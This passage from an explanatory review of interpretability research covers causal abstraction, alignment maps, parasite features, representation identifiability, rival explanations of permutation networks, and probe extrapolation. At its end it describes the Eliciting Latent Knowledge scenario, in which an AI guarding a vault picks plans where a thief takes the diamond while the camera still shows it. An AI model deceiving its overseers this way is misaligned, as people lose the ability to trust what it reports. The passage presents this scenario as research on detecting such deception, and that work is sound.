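If all five hold, any algorithm that solves the same task is a causal abstraction of the network under some alignment map, with an IIA of 100%. The swaps use only values that arise from running the network on real inputs, including runs with earlier swaps.

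The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability one. The third can fail in theory, because some language models may be unable to rank certain tokens first whatever the activation, but this seems rare in practice.

The map in the proof works like a lookup table. Since no two inputs share an activation, each activation identifies its input. The map can therefore re-express each activation so that every coordinate identifies the input. This is possible because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not. Any coordinate can then stand for any variable, because the input determines the variable's value.

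After the coordinate for B₁ is swapped, it identifies the source, while the other coordinates still identify the base. No ordinary run produces this combination, so whoever builds the map can choose which activation it converts back into. She works out what the algorithm would output with B₁ from the source and everything else from the base, then chooses an activation that makes the network produce that output. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists, and there are always enough of them to find one the map hasn't already used.

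The person who built the table has then run the algorithm, and the network has only converted an activation into an answer. The elaborate probe that replays an Othello game from a list of moves has the same problem. Here, though, the match also holds after every swap, so interventions don't rule the problem out as they were supposed to.

### Untrained networks

The theorem does not establish whether training can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues tried to train one, using a reversible neural network as the alignment map. They applied it to networks with random weights, which do not solve the task and so fall outside the theorem.

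In the best of five runs on an untrained copy of the small equality network, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

They also tested Pythia language models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it uses the order to choose the name. Only the two larger models ever learned the task. Yet with a nonlinear map at the middle layer, IIA was perfect for untrained models of every size. (It was somewhat lower for the two smallest models after training, perhaps because their activations had bunched together in a way that made them harder for the map to separate.)

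The largest model began to get these sentences right only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had an IIA near 100% before training began and throughout it. One- and two-layer maps became perfect later in training, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained.

An untrained model cannot pick out the right name, but some activations at its middle layer will make it produce "Juana" and others will make it produce "Kristi", so the map only has to learn which to use. Such a model fails the definition of causal abstraction even without an intervention, because swapping an input with itself leaves the activation unchanged and the model gives its usual wrong answer. IIA can miss this because it averages over swaps between different inputs. An easy precaution is to compare IIA with the network's ordinary accuracy and be suspicious when IIA is much higher.

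### What linear maps assume

A rotation cannot store a lookup table. If it assigns one coordinate to the variable, swapping that coordinate is a patch along a single direction, like those that Makelov and colleagues studied. Every swap moves the base activation along that direction, by an amount that depends only on the base and source activations' components in that direction.

Restricting the search to rotations assumes that the network stores each variable in its own set of directions, which is a version of the linear representation hypothesis. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols are a known exception. They can use a direction to record which symbol occurred and the size of the activation to record where it occurred, so no fixed direction holds the position. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a less serious problem because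 a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can assign two coordinates to it. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that was stored nonlinearly, but most searches have looked only for variables stored linearly.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear maps can also produce matches that have little to do with how a network works. A general reversible linear map allows swaps of the form

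h′ = h_base + (r·h_source − r·h_base)w

Here r is the direction the swap reads from and w is the direction it writes to. They are the same if the map is a rotation, but can differ in other linear maps as long as r·w = 1.

Their thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "the key" takes "is" and "the keys" takes "are". A direction in the model controls the number of the verb. They then add one neuron that records whether the subject is male or female and has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. Gender has no effect on the verb in the new model, but a linear map can make it look as if it does.

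Some made-up numbers show how. Let g be −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Let n be −3 for both, since both are singular, and suppose that the verb is plural when n is above 1 and singular when it is below −1. The alignment map re-expresses (g, n) as

(g, n − 3g)

which is linear and reversible. For "the man" the new coordinates are (−1, 0), and for "the woman" they are (1, −6). Copying the first coordinate from "the woman" into the run on "the man" gives (1, 0). Converting back gives g = 1 and n = 0 + 3 = 3, so the verb becomes plural. The swap appeared to change only gender. But keeping n − 3g fixed while g rises by 2 forces n to rise by 6.

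Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this kind of feature a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. Unlike in the subspace-patching illusion, neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant.

They prove that such a map exists whenever the inputs are separated well enough. Take the case where the two directions are at right angles. Let D be the minimum distance between the two classes along the reading direction, and s the largest spread within a class. Along the steering direction, let M be the furthest any activation lies from zero, T the threshold for controlling the output, and G the smallest distance from any activation to a threshold. If λ is the strength with which the map ties the directions together (3 in the example), then a swap between classes moves the activation at least λD, which has to exceed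 M + T. A swap within a class moves it at most λs, which has to stay below G. A suitable λ exists if

(M + T)/D < G/s

In the example, M is 3, T is 1, D is 2 and s is 0, so any λ above 2 works. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, but under stricter conditions. A rotation cannot amplify a small difference between classes, so the difference must already be large.

The inequality guarantees that swaps between classes have the predicted effect and that swaps within a class don't change the output. The result is stated as full causal abstraction, but that also requires the network's ordinary answers to match the algorithm's. They don't match for gender and verbs, since "the woman" normally takes a singular verb, so this example fails the same simple check as the untrained networks.

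### Gender, carrying and addition

The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation, applies a linear map to the first two coordinates, and swaps one of them. In Pythia-1B, this map was enough to make the subject's gender control whether the model favoured singular or plural verbs. It worked better than rotations in both Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B. In GPT-2 Medium, it and rotations worked about equally well, each multiplying the odds of the intended verb form by roughly 12 at its best layer. Rotations may therefore find parasite features in real models too, though Sutter, Yao and colleagues do not settle on an explanation.

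Unlike gender in English verb agreement, carrying a one in addition is a plausible variable. It also passes the check on ordinary answers, because Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right. An interpretability benchmark had proposed that the model might add the ones and the tens separately and use a variable to record whether to carry. There is a one to carry in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers had failed to find such a variable using rotations, but they found one using the slightly more flexible map.

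Sutter, Yao and colleagues then trained maps that made a carry worth a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. If it is worth 7, for example, the same swap should turn 91 into 84. The maps worked at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Since the model surely has no variable for a carry worth 7, success with 10 is not much evidence that it has one for an ordinary carry.

This does not prove that the map for 10 is parasitic. A model with a genuine carry variable would also separate sums that carry from sums that don't, and a map could connect that difference to any steering direction. A removal test adds some evidence. When the researchers removed the two-dimensional plane that the map had found, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The model's accuracy barely depends on the plane, although the researchers acknowledge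 that other components might have compensated for its loss. The model could still represent carrying in some other form, perhaps a nonlinear one.

They also plotted what the model does at each point in the plane. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones. In the parasitic cases, both classes of input lay in a region where the output did not change. The regions that changed the output lay to either side, along a diagonal perpendicular to the one separating the classes. The positions of the inputs are probably a better sign of whether a case is parasitic than the right angle is, because a linear map can stretch the plane and change its angles.

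### Rocks, automata and re-coding

Philosophers raised a version of this problem long before anyone searched for alignment maps. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, on a simple view of computation, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Suppose a program takes a simple machine through states A, B and A, and a rock passes through three physical states in a row. If we label the rock's first and third states A and its second state B, then on this view the rock has run the program. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. These are called triviality arguments because, if they succeed, the claim that something computes is empty.

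Chalmers replied in 1996 that the labels only record what happened. To implement a program, a system would also have to go through the right states if it had started differently. He also required the system's states to have parts that correspond to each part of the computation and have the right causal relations to one another. A rock whose history has only been labelled meets neither requirement.

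Interchange interventions test roughly what Chalmers required. They check, for each variable separately, what would happen if it had a different value. Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues is a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because the match is trivial even under these requirements.

Each coordinate of an alignment map can depend on every neuron in the layer, so a defender of Chalmers might say that these coordinates are not real parts. But the coordinates of a rotation can also depend on every neuron. A rule that excluded coordinates for this reason would also exclude the trained equality network, in which no group of neurons matched B₁ or B₂.

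Geiger and colleagues give a simple circuit that makes the choice harder. It solves the equality task with binary inputs, and computes

D₁ = (x₁ equals x₂)

D₂ = the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs

It then outputs D₂. Nothing in the circuit uses D₁, and the circuit has no separate variable for whether the second pair matches. But we can recover that variable, B₂, from D₁ and D₂ as (D₁ equals D₂). Re-coding (D₁, D₂) as (B₁, B₂) is reversible, and it makes the two-step algorithm a causal abstraction of the circuit.

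Suppose neither pair matches, so D₁ is false and D₂ is true. In the new coordinates, B₁ and B₂ are both false. Setting B₁ to true and converting back gives D₁ = true and D₂ = false, so the answer changes to no, as the algorithm predicts. But the answer changed only because D₂ changed, and the re-coding computed that change. Changing D₁ alone would have had no effect.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the two-step algorithm. They take a claim of implementation to mean that a certain kind of control is possible, and the re-coding provides that control. They deny that every such claim is a good explanation. Their position is consistent, but it means that a perfect IIA no longer supports the conclusion most people would draw from it, that the network solves the task by those steps.

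### Asking the map to generalise

One reply to the theorem is that it proves only that a map exists. Building the lookup table requires complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, and a table built from a sample would have no entries for other inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues make this point themselves and call the construction an extreme form of overfitting. In one experiment, they trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names, and IIA was low.

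This is a good reason to test maps on new kinds of input. Ordinary held-out examples are not enough, since the maps that scored so well on untrained networks were tested on pairs not used to train the maps. Multi-layered reversible networks learned the maps for two of the three equality-task algorithms and for the sentences with names. They failed on the third algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer, and IIA there stayed at around 50%. Geiger and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they write that even these networks could not learn the maps.

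Testing on new words does not always expose a spurious map either. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B short reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the sentiment. They trained a map to make the review's topic, food or entertainment, control whether the model answered "positive" or "negative". None of the test nouns and adjectives had appeared in training, but swaps between topics still multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37. Food words apparently share a direction in the model, so a map trained on "dinner" and "dessert" also works on "breakfast", even though its link from topic to answer is spurious.

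### Restricting the maps

Another reply is to allow only simple maps. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task, while the most complex nonlinear map scored near 100% from the start of training. The linear maps' IIA is therefore more informative about whether the network has learned the task.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn it into a formal argument for linear maps. Even the linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. As with simple probes, using a method that assumes linear storage to find out how a network stores information is also somewhat circular.

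The results on parasite features make it harder to decide which maps to allow, because the map that found them adds only a two-by-two linear map to a rotation. But a researcher who allows only rotations may miss variables that the network uses. When rotations failed to find a carry variable in Llama, the model may have had none, or it may have stored one in a form that rotations cannot isolate.

A more practical approach is to test the same class of maps on cases where it should fail, such as the carry worth 7 or a network with random weights. If the maps do as well on these controls as on the proposed algorithm, a high IIA is little evidence that the network uses that algorithm. If they do much worse, the maps' flexibility is a less likely explanation for the high IIA. This approach still depends on someone thinking of the right controls.

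### Judging an algorithm by its predictions

Geiger and colleagues would judge a proposed algorithm by what it helps researchers predict. Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces. If she does it by working out whether each pair matches and then comparing the results, she should also manage with arrows pointing up and down, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, she was not making a general comparison with the faces. Similarly, an account of how a network works should help predict what the network does with inputs that nobody used to find the account, or after further training.

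There is some evidence that this can work. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models. Checking those variables helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. For example, an altered version might switch the currency in a question about whether a price falls between two numbers.

Testing predictions works well against the lookup table, which predicts nothing for inputs outside it. It also rules out the idea that gender controls verb number, since that idea predicts plural verbs after "the woman". It is less decisive about the circuit that never uses D₁, because that circuit and the two-step algorithm both give the right answer for all sixteen possible inputs. Their answers would differ only if something changed, for instance if training on a new task altered one comparison and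 left the rest of the circuit alone.

Geiger and colleagues expect predictions to hold up when an algorithm's variables are "native to how the system works". That is plausible, but it gives no way to recognise such variables in advance. They also accept that the right restriction on maps may depend on the kind of system or task.

For carrying, the model's mistakes might be more useful than its correct answers. If Llama relies on the coordinate that the map found, the tens digit should usually be one too high when the coordinate wrongly indicates a carry. If the tens digit is right anyway, the model is getting it from somewhere else. With accuracy above 99%, researchers would need many sums, or harder ones, to find enough mistakes.

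## Whether the explanation is unique

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions rule out every alternative except harmless relabellings, such as swapping the names of two variables. Interpretability papers usually show that an explanation fits the evidence, but not whether a different one would also fit.

Alternative explanations can use different coordinates for the same layer, place the same variable in different neurons, or describe different algorithms. Researchers have proved fairly strong results about coordinates. Most of the evidence so far suggests that locations and algorithms are not unique.

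### Rotating a layer

Suppose a layer of a network outputs the two numbers h = (2, 1) for some input, and the next layer computes a weighted sum with weights w = (1, 3). The result is 2 + 3 = 5. We can build a second network by rotating both lists of numbers by about 53 degrees. The rotation R turns any pair (u, v) into (0.6u − 0.8v, 0.8u + 0.6v), so

h′ = Rh = (0.4, 2.2) and w′ = Rw = (−1.8, 2.6)

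w′·h′ = −0.72 + 5.72 = 5

The two rotations cancel for every input, so the networks compute the same function. But if the first neuron of the original network tracked word length, no single neuron of the new network would, because each mixes both of the old numbers. A linear probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) can still recover the length, since it gives 0.24 + 1.76 = 2, the old first number.

This works only where the network passes h directly from one weighted sum to the next, roughly as in a residual stream. If a ReLU acts on h, the rotation changes which numbers are negative and so which ones become zero, and the next layer cannot undo that. It can then usually undo only reordering the neurons and multiplying each one by a positive number.

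### When a layer is fixed up to a linear map

A language model's last step compares its final activation f(x) with a vector g(y) for each possible token y:

p(y given x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that models in a large family that includes this one are identifiable up to a linear map. The main step is short. Pick a reference token y₀. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and y₀ is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), so two models that give identical probabilities must agree on this number for every token. If f(x) has m entries, take m tokens and put their difference vectors into the columns of a matrix L for one model and L′ for the other. Then

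Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = Af′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

The diversity condition requires m tokens whose difference vectors point in independent directions, and final activations that also span the whole space. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so the condition is easy to meet.

So if a linear probe can decode a property from the last layer of one model, a linear probe can also decode it from the last layer of the other. But A can stretch the space as well as rotate it, so two models with identical outputs can differ in the angle between two directions, or in how much of the layer's variance a property accounts for. Reverse predictivity, the measure Kutluozen and colleagues proposed, depends on the layer's coordinates as well as on the function the network computes.

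Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities in practice, and the result does not automatically extend to models that almost do. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. One classifier might put the images of each category in their own cluster, while a second uses the same clusters but assigns them to the categories in a different order. If both have large output weights, both are almost certain of the right category, so their probabilities nearly match. Yet for some reorderings, no linear map turns one layout into the other. The researchers also found that some networks trained to sort small photographs into ten categories had similar accuracy but very different representations.

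KL divergence does limit the difference if neither model ever gives any token a probability below some τ. Let d be the root-mean-square distance between the two models' logits, the scores that they convert into probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that a small d makes the representations close to linearly related, and that

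d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. The bound therefore has little practical use.

They also trained "student" networks to imitate a teacher that classified pictures of birds. Linear probes could decode 33 attribute values of the pictures, such as crest colours, from the teacher. Students trained to minimise KL divergence classified the birds better than students trained to match the teacher's logits, but linear probes for the attributes were barely above chance on them (about 3%). With one version of the method, probes on the students trained to match logits came within 17 points of their accuracy on the teacher. So a student can reproduce a teacher's answers well while losing a property that researchers had validated in the teacher.

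All these results concern the last layer. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend them to earlier ones. They show that if training fixes a network's outputs, it also fixes the activations at an earlier layer up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ

Here 1 + L limits how much the rest of the network stretches or shrinks small distances, and c and Δ do not depend on the model. The error is zero when L is zero, but the square root is already 0.46 when L is 0.1. Most classifiers give the same answer to many different inputs, so they have to shrink some distances greatly, and the guarantee may be weak for them. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on L is hard to test.

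They also distinguish between getting the same representation in every training run, which they call statistical identifiability, and recovering the variables that generated the data, which they call structural identifiability. Structural identifiability requires further assumptions about the data. Two runs could produce the same representation without it containing the variables that researchers expect.

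### Probes that give the same verdict in new coordinates

If networks that behave identically can use different coordinates, a conclusion about what a layer represents should not depend on the coordinates. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, turn this into a requirement for choosing probes. They extend the linear result to output steps that add a constant to each score. The last-layer activations of two networks with the same outputs are then related by an affine map, which is a linear map plus a shift:

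h′ = Ah + b

They ask that, for every probe in a family and every such map, the family also contain a probe that gives the same reading from h′ as the original does from h. Linear probes meet this condition, because if the original has weights w, the new one can have weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and an adjusted constant. Probes that can use only one neuron do not meet it, as the rotated network shows.

Lee and Kondor also want probes to be simple. They require the family to have a finite number of adjustable coefficients and to include the sum of any two of its probes. They prove that the only families that meet all these requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of activations, which is enough for XOR. In a test with 64 dimensions, linear probes scored 50.1% on XOR and degree-2 probes scored 100%.

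The theorem is not very restrictive in practice. Two-layer probes of a fixed width also remain in the same family under affine changes, since their first step is a weighted sum that can absorb the change. The theorem excludes them only because adding two of them gives a wider probe. A linear probe's result can still depend on the coordinates because of how researchers fit it. Many add a penalty on large weights, which favours directions along which activations vary a lot, and stretching the space changes which directions those are. The argument for affine maps also relies on the last layer. Lee and Kondor say that middle layers may allow other changes of coordinates, which could justify other families of probes.

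### Blocks that keep their causal meaning

A variable may occupy a block of several coordinates, such as when a model arranges the days of the week in a circle. Training may determine the block but not the coordinates within it. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask whether an intervention on such a block still means the same thing after those coordinates change.

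The theorem concerns causal abstractions in which each high-level variable depends on one block of coordinates and interventions set whole blocks at a time. It covers every reversible change of coordinates. A change preserves all such abstractions if it re-codes each block separately and then, at most, moves coordinates to new positions, provided researchers update their record of which coordinates belong to which variable. Any change that isn't of this form breaks at least one abstraction.

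A change that mixes blocks shows what can go wrong. Take two binary variables x₁ and x₂, each its own block, and re-code them as

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂

In the new coordinates, setting x₁ to 0 means copying y₂ into y₁, so the value written to y₁ depends on the current state and is no longer fixed. Recovering x₁ also takes both y₁ and y₂, so x₁ and x₂ no longer have separate blocks.

The circuit that Geiger and colleagues described computes D₁ and D₂, but it can be re-coded as the two-step algorithm's B₁ and B₂. This re-coding mixes blocks in the same way, since B₂ is true when D₁ equals D₂. By this standard, the D and B descriptions are not just two labellings of the same variables. But the theorem does not establish which description is right, because it takes one set of blocks as given.

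A change that mixes blocks can also leave a particular abstraction intact. For example, suppose one high-level variable is x₁ XOR x₂ and another is x₃ XOR x₄. Replacing x₁ with x₁ XOR x₃, and x₂ with x₂ XOR x₃, mixes the blocks, but x₃ appears twice in the first variable and cancels, so both variables keep their values. Zaghw and colleagues tested the theory only in a small synthetic experiment, where interventions transferred between separately trained networks had roughly the intended effects.

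### Searching for every explanation

Even if a layer's coordinates were fixed, researchers could still disagree about which neurons hold a variable and what the network does with it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, which computed XOR, had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

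Their first search started from the network. They listed every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links inputs to the output, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations. Their second search started from algorithms. They took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate gates with an IIA of 100%.

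| What they counted in the XOR network | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Average number of consistent interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Candidate algorithms with a perfect causal match | 2 of the 2 tested |
| Perfect matches to groups of neurons, over both algorithms | 159 |

A neuron can have two different labels that both fit every input. Suppose it computes x₁ + x₂, where each input is 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as "true", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5 instead.

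The theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues relied on alignment maps of unlimited complexity. Méloux and colleagues matched variables only to groups of neurons, but still found competing explanations.

They repeated the search on networks trained on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and groups of neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

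The explanations probably disagree less than these counts suggest. Adding an unneeded connection to a working circuit can produce another working circuit, which counts separately. A logic gate also has only four possible inputs, so researchers have few chances to tell explanations apart. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But two incompatible algorithms are enough to show that an explanation is not unique, and both algorithms the researchers tried on the XOR network fitted perfectly.

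### Three accounts of multiplying permutations

In 2023 and 2024, three teams studied the same kind of small network and published three accounts of how it works. The network composes permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, so the full multiplication table has 14,400 entries. Given permutations a and b, the network scores every permutation c, and its answer is the one with the highest score. The correct answer is ab, which means doing b and then a.

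Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, built on the discovery that a network had learned modular addition by using a Fourier transform. They knew from mathematics that this was a special case of something more general. One can replace each permutation a with a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices matches composing permutations:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

They proposed that the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each c by

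tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ leaves everything in place, and the trace is as large as it can be. With the simplest 5×5 matrices, the trace just counts the objects that stay in place. It is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for a wrong one.

The evidence for Chughtai and colleagues' account looked strong. Traces for two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. The tables that convert permutations into activations used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly as many as the two sets of matrices need. The researchers could also extract the product matrix from the hidden layer. Removing what they classed as noise did not hurt the network's performance and often improved it.

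Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that the input each neuron receives from a permutation takes only a few distinct values, which depend on the coset the permutation belongs to. For example, all the permutations that move object 1 to place 5 form a coset.

A neuron can test whether the product belongs to this coset. The permutation applied first moves object 1 to some place j. The other permutation moves whatever is in some place k to place 5. The product moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when j = k. The neuron computes

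ReLU(v(j) − v(k))

where v is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for the five places. A positive result rules the coset out. A result of zero means either that j = k or that the difference was negative, and another neuron with the signs reversed can check for the latter. Enough of these tests identify the product.

Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number that records whether a permutation is even or odd. They also argued that counting cosets would produce much of the first team's evidence. For the 5×5 matrices, the trace of abc⁻¹ equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, which is also the number of cosets of this kind that contain both ab and c. Correlations between the scores and the traces therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts.

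They then intervened on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of the input from one permutation reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as the coset account predicts. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, so that each neuron also responds to negative differences, reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account does not predict this improvement.

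Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) introduced a different kind of test in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They reasoned that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every input. They wrote programs that use an explanation to build an idealised network. For each pair of inputs, a program calculates the minimum lead the right answer could have in the idealised network and the maximum amount by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the minimum lead is larger than the maximum difference, the real network must be right on that pair.

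They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. On 100 newly trained networks, the program based on cosets guaranteed an accuracy of 0% every time. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds to run a network on every input. Its guarantee was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Many of the networks where it failed did not fit the new explanation. Among the 55% that did fit, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

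The new explanation supplied details missing from the earlier ones. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU step, where the matrices are supposed to be multiplied, as a black box. Stander and colleagues had not determined which values a neuron should take on each coset, or how the output weights should use the results. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves, and that each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors. In one common case there are five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, which gives 25 pairs.

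The input weights of such a neuron have both the pattern the first team found and the one the second team found. Both teams had therefore described something real about individual neurons. They disagreed about how the neurons work together, and neither had fully worked that out.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also repeated the second team's interventions on a network that the coset explanation cannot fit. The results went in the same direction as before, so the interventions were weaker evidence than they had seemed. A guarantee of 0% is also weak evidence against the coset explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and the researchers accept that theirs may have been too pessimistic about cosets. A high guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is unique either, because another explanation might support an equally good program.

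*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses the second team's setup and aims to compute where a network will end up before training starts. Its construction uses only the multiplication table and how permutations act on the inputs. Nobody can fit such a prediction to the trained weights, so it is a useful kind of test for any of these accounts.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers would say that it doesn't matter much whether an explanation is unique, as long as it lets people predict and control a network. Méloux and colleagues call this the pragmatic view and compare it to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They also see it in the argument over Makelov and colleagues' patching results, where one reply was that a direction found by search still predicts and controls the output,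 whatever the network normally does with it.

On the other view, an explanation should describe the process that actually produces the output, so two incompatible explanations cannot both be right. Méloux and colleagues conclude that finding such an explanation requires stricter criteria than the usual ones. Preferring the simplest explanation was not enough in their experiments. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out, and testing it in several ways.

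Some rival explanations are incomplete versions of the same one. The neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ counts active inputs rather than acting as an OR gate or an AND gate, and either label omits part of the count. The two early accounts of permutation networks were likewise incomplete versions of one explanation. When a more detailed description explains why both rivals seemed to work, researchers have good reason to prefer it. Such a description might not resolve all 159 matches in the XOR network, though.

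Supporters of the pragmatic view also have to specify what an explanation should predict, and under what conditions. The coset account correctly predicted the results of several interventions but could not guarantee a network's accuracy. Broader tests of prediction, such as those Geiger and colleagues recommend, will usually eliminate some explanations and so reduce the practical difference between the two views. That difference remains large where researchers cannot check the answer. If two explanations agree on every case with a known answer but disagree about whether a model is lying in some other case, their past success at prediction gives no reason to choose between them.

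### Testing whether two networks share an explanation

Deciding whether an explanation is unique also requires a rule for when two explanations count as the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if they explain exactly the same networks. Their test based on this idea can compare two networks without anyone stating either explanation.

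For each network, they make variants by altering components that don't affect its performance on the task. They then check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for linear changes of coordinates. They do this once for each network in every round, and calculate

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of times a network's own variant was at least as close. If the two networks work the same way, each comparison should be like a coin toss, so s is about n and congruity is near 1. If a network's own variant always wins, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

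Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers that they had programmed by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers was a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms they used sorted the list, and two counted its elements. They compared 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks that ran the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

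They also tested language models on sentences like the one in which John gives a bag to Mary. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and the researchers don't know why.

The method needs a circuit to determine which components it can safely alter, but Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that there may be many such circuits. Low congruity can also be hard to interpret, because networks with nearly the same outputs can have representations that no linear map relates.

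Sun and Toneva's definition is still useful for comparing explanations of a single network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues show that a neuron can respond to cosets without having the matrix structure that their own explanation requires. The coset explanation therefore allows networks that theirs excludes, so the two are not equivalent, even though the neurons in every network they examined fit the coset pattern.

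## Reading a state when nobody knows the right answer

Researchers validate a probe on cases where they know the answer, but it would be most useful on cases where they don't. Call any rule that turns an activation into a reading a readout. Two readouts, r and r′, can satisfy

r(h) = r′(h) = the correct label, for every labelled activation h

and still disagree about activations that have no label. This is the extrapolation problem. Accuracy on the labelled cases, or on fresh cases of the same kind, gives no reason to prefer either readout.

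Two probes can get every label right and still disagree about a new statement, even in a layer with only two numbers. Suppose every labelled true statement gives the activation (1, 1) and every labelled false one gives (−1, −1). Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both get every label right. If a new statement gives (1, −1), the first probe outputs "true" and the second outputs "false". One reliable label for an activation like (1, −1) would help decide between them, but sometimes nobody can provide it. More examples like the old ones would not help, because both probes already get those right.

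### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI system that guards a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. The system includes a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a plan of action to predict what the camera will show next. The system then searches for plans whose predicted footage people would approve of. Some of those plans might let a thief take the diamond while the camera continues to show it.

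To predict such footage accurately, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. Researchers could try to extract this information by training a reporter, which is in effect a probe that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can only train it on cases where people are sure of the answer.

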